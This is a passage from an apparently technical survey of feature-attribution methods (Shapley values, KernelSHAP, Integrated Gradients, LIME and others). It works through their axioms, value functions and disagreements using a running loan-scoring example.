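Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows with a counterexample that local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not imply symmetry. The counterexample is a rule that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the drop it causes. In the running example, removing the wage first gives (5, 0, 0), and removing the savings first gives (3, 2, 0). Both orders satisfy the three properties, but they can credit interchangeable features differently. If two such features produce 1 point each alone and 3 together, the one removed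 first gets 2 and the other gets 1.

The theorem holds once we add symmetry as a fourth condition and apply both symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input. Van Batenburg also corrects the theorem's original formula, which can give the wrong total when a feature is missing. These corrections don't change SHAP's values, but users have to accept symmetry as a separate assumption.

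The proof translates the model into a game and applies Young's theorem. Young's argument applies consistency in both directions to show that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two models gets the same attribution in both. Deleting every pure effect that doesn't involve a feature therefore doesn't change that feature's attribution.

The rest is an induction on the number of non-zero pure effects. If there are none, all features are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each of them zero. Otherwise, for any feature missing from at least one group with a non-zero pure effect, deleting the groups that lack it leaves a smaller problem that we have already solved. Any features that belong to every such group are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

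In the running example, the savings take part only in the joint effect of 2 with the wage. If we delete the wage's own effect, the wage and savings become interchangeable and split the 2 equally, so the savings get 1. The payroll account takes part in no effect and gets 0. The wage takes part in both effects and gets the remaining 4.

### The Shapley kernel

LIME also fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on masks. Lundberg and Lee worked out which settings would make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. There must be no complexity penalty, and a mask with k of the d features switched on must have the weight

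π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k features on. This is the Shapley kernel. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, which forces the fitted function to match the model exactly at the reference input and at x. Among the remaining masks, those with very few or very many features on count most. With ten features, a mask with one feature on has a weight of 0.1, and a mask with five on has about 0.0014. LIME's kernel gives the highest weights only to masks with nearly everything on.

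The running example shows why the regression works. With three features, the six remaining masks all have the same weight. Call the coefficients a, b and c for the wage, savings and payroll account, with a + b + c = 5. When only the wage is on, the model gives 3 and the fitted function gives a, so the squared error is (a − 3)². When everything except the wage is on, the model gives 0 and the fitted function gives b + c, which equals 5 − a, so the squared error is (a − 5)². Treating the other masks in the same way gives a total of

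(a − 3)² + (a − 5)² + b² + (b − 2)² + 2c².

The minimum is at a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, which already sum to 5. Least squares estimates averages, and a Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions.

The result changes with other weights, for example if masks with two features on count twice as much as masks with one. Without the condition on the total, the best coefficients would then be 4.33, 1.33 and 0, which sum to 5.67. To bring the total down to 5, the regression subtracts 0.22 from each coefficient, which leaves the payroll account with −0.22. Any weights that depend only on the number of features on, and are infinite when none or all of them are on, satisfy completeness, symmetry and linearity. The Shapley kernel also satisfies the dummy axiom.

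Van Batenburg's proof for any number of features uses the condition on the total to eliminate one coefficient. This leaves a regression matrix that is a multiple of I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is all ones. This matrix is easy to invert, and multiplying out gives the weights in Shapley's formula. In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of masks, because the number of masks doubles with each extra feature.

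### Integrated Gradients

Shapley values switch each feature from its reference value to its actual value in one jump. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the features together along a straight line and adds up their effects on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

It needs the model's derivatives, not just queries. In the running example, the point at stage t is (t, t, t). The derivative with respect to the wage is 3 + 2t, which averages 4 as t goes from 0 to 1. The derivative for savings is 2t, which averages 1, and for the payroll account it is 0. The result is again (4, 1, 0).

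Where the model is locally flat, the derivative at x is zero, so using it alone can miss a feature's effect. Integrating along the line avoids this problem. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and Integrated Gradients still credits the feature with the whole rise. But the method needs a continuous function. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, and its derivative is zero everywhere else, so Integrated Gradients would give every feature zero.

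Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the reference input to x, while the Shapley value averages over the d! routes that change one feature at a time. With a reference input of zeros, they agree on any product of distinct features, such as x₁x₂, but not in general. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, whereas the Shapley value gives ½ to each. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the line, and the Shapley value again gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

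They also presented a uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients, but it too has counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the theorem by adding conditions. One is that no feature gets a negative attribution if moving features towards their actual values never lowers the output. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this condition allows only methods that average over routes that never turn back. Both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are such methods. Among those that use a single route, only Integrated Gradients also satisfies symmetry and gives the same attributions when a feature is rescaled, say from pounds to pence.

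### How compelling are the axioms?

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) treats completeness as the essential axiom because it ties the attributions to the quantity the user wants to explain. Completeness alone is too weak, since giving all 5 points to the payroll account would satisfy it. The alternatives the paper recommends also satisfy the dummy axiom. One family averages over orders with unequal probabilities. If the savings come before the wage with probability p, the wage gets 3 + 2p and the savings get 2 − 2p. Another divides each pure effect into unequal shares.

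Symmetry selects p = ½, and it is easier to doubt. If people save out of their wages, one could argue for always adding the wage first, which gives (3, 2, 0). *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry in this way to bring in causal knowledge, and describes the four axioms as often too restrictive for explaining models. Without such knowledge, the equal split is a sensible default.

Some purposes do not require completeness. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes the wider class of probabilistic values, which average a feature's marginal contributions with weights that may differ from Shapley's. They satisfy linearity and dummy but need not satisfy completeness or symmetry. The LIME coefficients in the running example belong to this class. They are 3 + 2p for the wage and 2p for the savings, where p is the probability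 that a feature is on.

Linearity covers only sums of models. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 4. Approval then requires both a wage and savings, so the Shapley values for the decision are ½ and ½, while those for the score are 4 and 1. The axioms don't connect the two explanations, and an applicant who asks why a loan was refused needs the explanation of the decision. For models with several outputs, *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) argues that explanations that mix the outputs can't satisfy the usual axioms, which apply to each output separately.

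*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* raises a sharper objection, using a model that multiplies independent features centred at zero. Each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values. For x₁x₂ at (10, 0.1), each gets 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 1 per cent. The slopes, 0.1 and 10, show which change would matter most, and a local surrogate estimates them. Avoiding the equal split would require giving up completeness, symmetry or consistency as well as linearity, because Young's theorem gives the same formula without linearity.

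Lundberg and Lee offered evidence that people share the intuitions behind the axioms. They asked participants to divide credit in two small problems, and the answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. In one problem, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. This may be a fair division of the 2 points, but it doesn't show the pure effects, which are 5 for each symptom and −8 for their interaction. Nor can anyone infer from it that curing the cough would raise the score to 5. The experiment did not test whether dividing credit this way helps people predict the model's output.

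*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) identifies a conflict between completeness and a local version of the dummy axiom. For the lender with the £40,000 threshold, a local dummy axiom would assign income an attribution of zero for an applicant earning £60,000. With a reference income of £20,000, completeness would assign income the whole difference between approval and refusal. A method that divides up the prediction therefore can't also describe how the model behaves close to the input.

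They also prove that, for a smooth model, any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives the slopes multiplied by x − x′, plus a correction for how much the model bends. In the running example, the slopes at (1, 1, 1) give (5, 2, 0) and the correction is (−1, −1, 0). Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive because they lead different methods to similar answers. For a nearly linear model, though, agreement is desirable, and for other models the correction can be large.

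Their alternative keeps only linearity and a continuity condition, under which models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal attributions. They start with the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and choose attributions for those. Sums of such boxes approximate any continuous model, so these choices determine every other attribution. Each attribution turns out to be a weighted average of the model's outputs, possibly with negative weights:

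φ_j(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμ_{j,x}(y),

where μ_{j,x} describes the weights for feature j. In their introductory example, the attribution of a feature is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary evenly between 0 and 1. Applied to the running example, this gives 4 for the wage, 2.5 for the savings and 2 for the payroll account. These don't sum to the score, and the unused feature gets the average score of 2. Subtracting 2 from each leaves (2, 0.5, 0), the pure effects relative to the average applicant.

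The construction makes the choices explicit but doesn't help much in making them. Shapley values with a fixed reference input are also weighted sums of outputs, so they are one of many options within the framework. Someone with no reason to prefer one set of weights is no better off than someone choosing among axioms.

The uniqueness theorems apply only after we choose a value function, and that larger choice is left open. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the many ways of defining a value function give such different results that the uniqueness result becomes "meaningless". They prove a separate uniqueness theorem for the version with a single reference input, which they call Baseline Shapley. Two analysts can accept all four axioms and calculate exactly, but still disagree about whether the payroll account contributed to the score,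 because one set absent features to zero and the other inferred them from the features present.

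## What it means to leave a feature out

A Shapley value averages how much a model's output changes when a feature is added to those already present, but most models can't produce an output with features missing. The lender's formula requires a wage, so to calculate a score "without the wage", someone has to choose what to put in its place.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

The same problem arises well beyond Shapley values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, use the term removal-based explanation for any method that measures the effect of removing groups of features from a model. They describe 26 such methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it studies, and how it summarises the effects. Six of them show the range:

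| Method | How it removes features | What it studies | How it summarises the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Change when one feature goes |
| LIME for images | Sets them to a default, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted weighted sum |
| KernelSHAP | Takes them from random records | One prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation test | Takes them from random records | Error over a dataset | Change when one feature goes |
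| SAGE | Takes them from records that match the remaining features | Error over a dataset | Shapley values |
| L2X | Trains a second model that accepts missing features | Gap between the full and partial predictions | The few features that leave the smallest gap |

The three choices are independent. In the paper's extended version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert and colleagues recombined these choices to build and compare more than 60 new methods. KernelSHAP and the permutation test remove features in the same way, although KernelSHAP explains a single prediction and the permutation test ranks features for a whole dataset. An objection to that way of removing features therefore applies to both.

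Covert and colleagues also require that the output without a feature not depend on the value that the feature had. Blurring part of an image fails this test, because a large object such as a mountain is still visible afterwards. LIME for tables fails it too, because its replacement values still carry some information about the originals. When LIME switches off an income, it draws a replacement from one of the other bins, so a low earner always gets a higher income and a high earner a lower one.

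### Baseline, marginal and conditional value functions

Most of the debate about SHAP concerns three ways of defining v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. Let x_S be the explained input's values for those features, and let X_rest be the values of the other features in a record drawn at random from the data.

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest), where r is a fixed reference input.
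- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], an average over all records.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S], an average over only those records that match the explained input on S.

Suppose only the payroll account is present. The baseline version sets the wage and savings to zero and gets a score of 0. The marginal version takes the wage and savings of a random applicant, which gives 2 on average. The conditional version averages over applicants who have a payroll account. All of them have a wage, so it gives 4. These are the values for every set:

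| Features present | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wage | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Savings | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Payroll account | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wage, savings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wage, payroll account | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Savings, payroll account | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only where the payroll account is present and the wage is absent. Those two rows are enough to change all three Shapley values:

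| Value function | Wage | Savings | Payroll account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Marginal | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional | 1.083 | 0.833 | 1.083 | 3 |

Under the conditional version, the payroll account adds 2 points in the two orders where it comes first, 2.5 in the one order where it follows the savings alone, and nothing in the three orders where the wage comes before it. Its average over the six orders is 6.5/6, or 1.083, the same as for the wage.

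This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that contributes nothing. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the model f. The payroll account never changes the output of f, but it raises the conditional v from 2 to 4.

Averaging over data can also give different credit to features that the model treats alike. Suppose a model gives one point for each of two independent features, one that 90 per cent of applicants have and one that 10 per cent have. For an applicant with both, the baseline version with a reference of zeros credits each feature with 1. The marginal and conditional versions credit the common feature with 0.1 and the rare one with 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think it reasonable,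 because the rare feature explains more of the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Suppose a clerk types 1 into the wage field and copies the other fields from a randomly chosen application. The average score over many such entries is the marginal v for the wage. Typing a wage into a form doesn't give anyone a payroll account, so the clerk has no reason to choose applications that match the wage.

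In causal inference, the clerk's action is called an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. The marginal value function gives the expected result of this intervention. To justify using the function, Janzing and colleagues need to assume only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. They make no assumption about how wages, savings and accounts affect one another in the world.

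A simple example is the model f = x₁, where x₂ always equals x₁ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Conditional removal attributes ¼ to each feature, although the model ignores x₂. Marginal removal attributes the whole ½ to x₁.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but calculated marginal ones, as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations are the right quantity, and that attempts to bring the calculation closer to the conditional version make it worse.

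They also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, and the marginal version came closer to this. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals that quantity, so the marginal version could differ from it only through sampling error. The experiment shows how far apart the two versions can be, but it can't settle which one is right.

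### The case for conditional removal

Covert and colleagues start from the fact that models are usually trained to estimate an outcome from the available information. On that view, v(S) should be the estimate for someone when we know only their features in S. The laws of probability determine this estimate. If we know only that an applicant has a payroll account, it has to be the average score of payroll account holders, which is 4. The marginal version gives 2 for holders and non-holders alike.

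They prove that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with a given distribution of the data, both for models that estimate probabilities and for models that estimate averages. Some other rules are consistent with a different population. In the running example, the marginal figures would be correct if payroll accounts were unrelated to wages. The proof depends on reading v(S) as a prediction from partial information. Janzing and colleagues read v(S) as the result of an experiment on the model's inputs, so the theorem doesn't refute their reading.

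Supporters of conditional removal also object to off-manifold inputs. The clerk will sometimes enter a payroll account for an applicant with no wage. In the running example, this mismatch affects the four of the eight sets that contain either the wage or the account but not both. For each of these sets, half of the marginal version's queries and the baseline version's only query describe applicants who don't exist. A model's behaviour on such inputs can make an explanation misleading about the inputs that the model actually receives.

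A second model shows the tradeoff between conditional and marginal Shapley values. Let g(x) = 3x₃ + 2x₂x₃, which uses the payroll account where f uses the wage. Since these two features always agree, f and g give every real applicant the same score and have identical conditional Shapley values. The marginal values are (2.25, 0.75, 0) for f and (0, 0.75, 2.25) for g, so they show which of the two features each model uses. But f and g differ only on applicants who don't exist, so the marginal values can distinguish them only by including scores for such applicants.

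The marginal version suits an engineer checking whether the code uses a forbidden feature, and the conditional version suits a regulator concerned about indirect influence. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, similarly holds that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is better for every purpose.

Gnasso's simulation quantifies the difference for the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, with an unused feature x₂ that has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. All features have variance 1, and Gnasso measures importance over the whole dataset by dividing up the variance of the output. The term 2x₁ contributes a variance of 4, and x₂ alone explains 0.8² = 64 per cent of that, or 2.56. Knowing x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known, so the conditional Shapley value averages 2.56 and 0, giving x₂ an importance of 1.28 and leaving 2.72 for x₁. The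 marginal version gives x₁ all 4 and x₂ nothing.

Researchers disagree even about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal version has become dominant, that Lundberg and colleagues later endorsed it, and that the most widely used software computes it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Readers of a published SHAP value therefore need to check which version was computed.

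### Features that help without predicting

Both versions can give credit to a feature that says nothing about the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two measurements:

x₁ = target + noise, x₂ = noise.

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the target exactly. On its own, x₂ does not predict the target, but it lets the model remove the noise from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

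To see what Shapley values do here, let the target and the noise each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average prediction is 0. For two cases in which the target is 1, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are:

| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the first case, the marginal version gives all the credit to the noise measurement because x₁ is at its average. The conditional version splits the credit equally because neither measurement alone is informative about the target, but the two together determine it.

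Wilming and colleagues also analyse a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear model's weight on x₂ is −cs₁/s₂ times its weight on x₁. With c = 0.8 and s₁ twice s₂, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times the size of the informative feature's.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to determine whether a reading is unusually high, so an explanation will list age among the reasons for a diagnosis. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a loan model that likewise uses age to correct other variables that do predict default.

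Haufe and colleagues propose that a non-zero attribution should imply a statistical association between the feature and the target. They list methods that violate this condition, including LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, permutation tests and counterfactual explanations, though for Shapley values the result may depend on the value function. They argue that people rely on the condition whenever they use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, look for scientific discoveries or choose interventions. For example, a doctor who knew that age was unrelated to a disease might reject a good model because age appeared in its explanation.

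A natural reply is that the explanation describes the model correctly, since the model does subtract x₂ and its accuracy depends on doing so. In the example with noise of 1 or −1, a model with only x₁ has to guess whenever x₁ is 0, which happens half the time, so deleting x₂ as irrelevant would reduce accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. Janzing and colleagues state that their attributions concern only the program's inputs and output, not causes in the outside world.

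Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor. If the noise increased, both measurements would rise together and the prediction would stay the same. The prediction changes only if someone changes the x₂ input without changing x₁. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither implies that x₂ predicts the target. A list of attributions can mislead because it looks the same whether a feature carries information about the target or only removes noise from another feature.

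One way to avoid crediting suppressors is to measure how each feature varies with the model's output. In the example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But a measure that considers each feature separately can miss interactions, as DStump does.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) tries to keep the combinations while removing the misleading credit. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose averages 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 is normal after 100 grams of carbohydrate, but points to diabetes in someone who ate nothing. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. Conditional Shapley values then show carbohydrate as lowering the risk, which a reader could easily take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

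The misleading association appears because glucose has two causes, breakfast and diabetes. Learning the value of a common effect makes its causes informative about each other, which statisticians call collider bias. Martin and Haufe avoid this bias by treating the other features as set by intervention when they calculate a feature's contribution. If someone sets the glucose level from outside, it no longer gives any information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate intake gets a contribution of zero. Glucose still gets credit for the information it gives about diabetes once carbohydrate intake is known.

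Unlike SHAP, this method explains the outcome rather than a particular model's output. It also requires a correct causal diagram with no hidden common causes, which we can't get by querying the model.

### Estimating the conditional version

The marginal version needs only a dataset to draw from, while the conditional version needs the average output for each combination of known features. A dataset may contain no records that exactly match the explained input. Olsen and Christensen sort the methods for estimating the conditional average into two groups. Monte Carlo methods model how the features depend on one another, then draw plausible values for the absent ones. Regression methods instead train a new model to predict f(x) from only the features in S. The conditional average is the best such predictor under squared error.

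Eight features have 254 subsets, excluding the empty set and the full set, and the most accurate regression methods usually train a separate model for each. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so one network can handle every subset.

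Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN on simulated data with eight correlated features, for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. Methods that assumed normally distributed data did very well when the data were normal, but notably worse when the distribution changed. Simpler regressions were less accurate than TabPFN because they couldn't capture the interactions. Across the simulations and five real datasets, TabPFN was the most accurate in most cases. Tree-based methods did slightly better when the explained model was not smooth, but took much longer.

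### Confidence intervals

A SHAP value calculated from data is an estimate, but most software reports it without a margin of error. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for the conditional version of importance over a whole dataset. The calculation uses the squared gap between f(x) and v(S), where v(S) is an average of random draws. Noise in that average makes the squared gap too large. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, calculates the gap from each half and multiplies the two results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

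In simulations with 500 records and independent features, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true importance 91 to 96 per cent of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73 and 68 per cent, and larger samples did not fix this. The intervals are therefore least reliable for correlated features, which are the main reason for choosing the conditional version.

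Whitehouse and colleagues do the same for the marginal version. They estimate the average absolute SHAP value and the average squared one, which analysts often use to rank features. These SHAP values explain the true relationship between features and outcome, not a particular fitted model. Substituting a fitted model for the true relationship would introduce errors that shrink too slowly for a valid interval, so they add correction terms that cancel the largest part of these errors. The absolute value function also has a sharp corner at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the amount of data grows.

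Their proof assumes that any combination of features from two real records could also occur in the data. The running example breaks this assumption, because combining one applicant's wage with another's payroll account can give an impossible applicant. Nobody could learn the true average outcome for such an applicant from data. Gnasso's proof doesn't cover the example either, since it requires continuous features that don't determine one another.

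Gnasso suggests reporting a single importance for a group of features with correlations of about 0.9 or more. If we treat the wage and the payroll account as one feature, the marginal and conditional versions both give 2.25 points to the pair and 0.75 to savings.

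## Explanation methods as approximations over different neighbourhoods

In the running example, the wage's contribution to a score of 5 has ranged from about 1 to 5, depending on the method and its settings. Methods can disagree just as much on a real model, where there is no short formula to check the answers against.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. By this they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't mean differences in the values themselves, since 24 of them thought that values from different methods couldn't be compared.

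The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions count a feature only if its rank, its sign or both also match, and the last two compare the order of any features the user cares about. In the running example, the top two features are the wage and savings under the baseline Shapley values (4, 1, 0), and the wage and the payroll account under the conditional ones (1.083, 0.833, 1.083), so the feature agreement for k = 2 is ½.

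The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients with three other methods based on the model's gradient, the list of its slopes for each feature. Vanilla gradients are the slopes at x. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the slopes over randomly shifted copies of x. The data were records of criminal defendants, German loan applications, news articles and photographs.

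For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. Sampling noise probably does not explain the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

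On tabular data, vanilla gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers. For each pair of methods they used the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed best, but in 68 per cent of responses participants still judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants had to choose, they often cited a method's theory, its publication date or their own intuition. Of the 14 who said they met such conflicts in their work, seven relied on rules of thumb such as a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all, is based on these 14 people.

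### One definition for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace the disagreement to a shared design. They show that eight methods all fit a linear function to the model, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. In their general definition, which they call local function approximation, the explanation is

g* = argmin_{g ∈ G} E_{ξ∼Z}[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)].

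Here ξ is random noise drawn from a distribution Z, and x_ξ is the input obtained by adding ξ to x or multiplying x by ξ. G is a class of simple functions, and the loss ℓ measures the gap between f and g at x_ξ. A loss is valid if its average is zero exactly when g matches f throughout the neighbourhood.

This resembles LIME's optimisation problem, with the extra condition that f and g take the same kind of input. The default LIME software for tables breaks this condition because its surrogate receives only binned values. Han and colleagues also recommend testing g on perturbed inputs that were not used to fit it, to catch overfitting.

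Occlusion, another of the eight methods, sets one feature at a time to zero and measures how far the output drops. C-LIME, the last of the eight, is LIME without bins, a kernel or a complexity penalty.

| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla gradients | x plus normal noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
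| Integrated Gradients | Points tx, with t spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Points tx, with t close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by LIME's kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | Squared error |

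Gradient matching compares the slopes of f and g instead of their outputs. For SmoothGrad, the slopes of a linear g are its weights w, so the fit minimises

E‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = E[∇f(x + ξ)], the average slope over the neighbourhood, which is the definition of SmoothGrad. The constant term of g drops out because it doesn't affect the slope.

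C-LIME fits outputs over the same neighbourhood, and least squares gives w = E[ξ f(x + ξ)]/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. By Stein's lemma, this is again the average slope if f is smooth. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that the two methods converge to the same answer. Someone who can only query a model can therefore still estimate SmoothGrad by using C-LIME. However, in the paper's bounds, the number of samples grows at least in proportion to the number of features for C-LIME, but only with its logarithm for SmoothGrad.

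The equivalence fails for models with steps. For the lender with the £40,000 threshold, an applicant on £30,000 and a σ of £10,000, SmoothGrad gives income a weight of zero. C-LIME gives it 0.24 per £10,000, because some of the shifted copies cross the threshold. Gradient matching can't distinguish this model from a constant, so it is a valid loss only for smooth models.

For KernelSHAP, ξ is a mask of ones and zeros, and multiplying it by x sets the masked features to zero. If the chance of drawing a mask is proportional to its Shapley kernel weight π(ξ), the fit minimises

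Σ_ξ π(ξ) (f(x ⊙ ξ) − wᵀξ)²,

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. Drawing every mask with equal probability and weighting its error by π(ξ) leads to the same sum. With an exact match on the empty and full masks, this is Lundberg and Lee's regression, so its solution is the Shapley values for a reference input of zeros. Replacing π with LIME's kernel gives LIME.

Occlusion fits the scheme less well. In the running example, fitting g to the outputs with one feature switched on would give (3, 0, 0), but occlusion gives (5, 2, 0). Han and colleagues get the right answer by fitting g to the drop in output instead of the output itself. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had earlier used drops throughout. They choose the explanation φ that minimises

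E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where I is the change made to the input. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the gradient. Removing single features gives occlusion, and removing random groups according to the Shapley kernel gives Shapley values, in both cases after multiplying φ by x.

### The running example in one table

These are the explanations for f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1, 1). The neighbourhoods in the last three rows are not among the eight listed.

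| Method | Inputs compared | Wage | Savings | Payroll account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients, gradient × input | The applicant and immediate surroundings | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Normal noise around the applicant | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Occlusion | The applicant with one feature removed | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| LIME, q = 0.1 | Mostly masks with few features off | 4.82 | 1.82 | 0 |
| LIME, q = 1 | All masks equally | 4 | 1 | 0 |
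| KernelSHAP, zero reference | All masks, with the Shapley kernel | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the applicant | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, marginal | Masks filled in from random records | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | Masks filled in from matching records | 1.083 | 0.833 | 1.083 |
| MAPLE, small ridge penalty | Applicants in the data who share leaves | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

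A wage adds 3 + 2x₂ points, where x₂ is the level of savings. In the first seven rows, the figure for the wage is 3 plus twice the average level of savings over the inputs compared. That average is 1 when the neighbourhood is centred on the applicant, and ½ along the line from zero or over all masks. Likewise, the figure for savings is twice the average level of the wage.

Marginal KernelSHAP starts from the average applicant, so the wage rises only from ½ to 1. Savings average ¾ over the comparison, halfway between ½ and 1, so the wage's attribution is ½ × (3 + 2 × ¾) = 2.25. In the last two rows, the wage and the payroll account always vary together, so they share the credit.

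Explanation methods often disagree because some report a feature's slope while others multiply the slope by the feature's value. This example doesn't show that disagreement because every feature equals 1. Suppose instead that a linear score adds 0.1 points for each £1,000 of income and subtracts 1 for each missed payment. For an applicant with an income of £30,000 and two missed payments, vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give (0.1, −1), which ranks missed payments first. The other five methods in Han and colleagues' list give (3, −2), which ranks income first.

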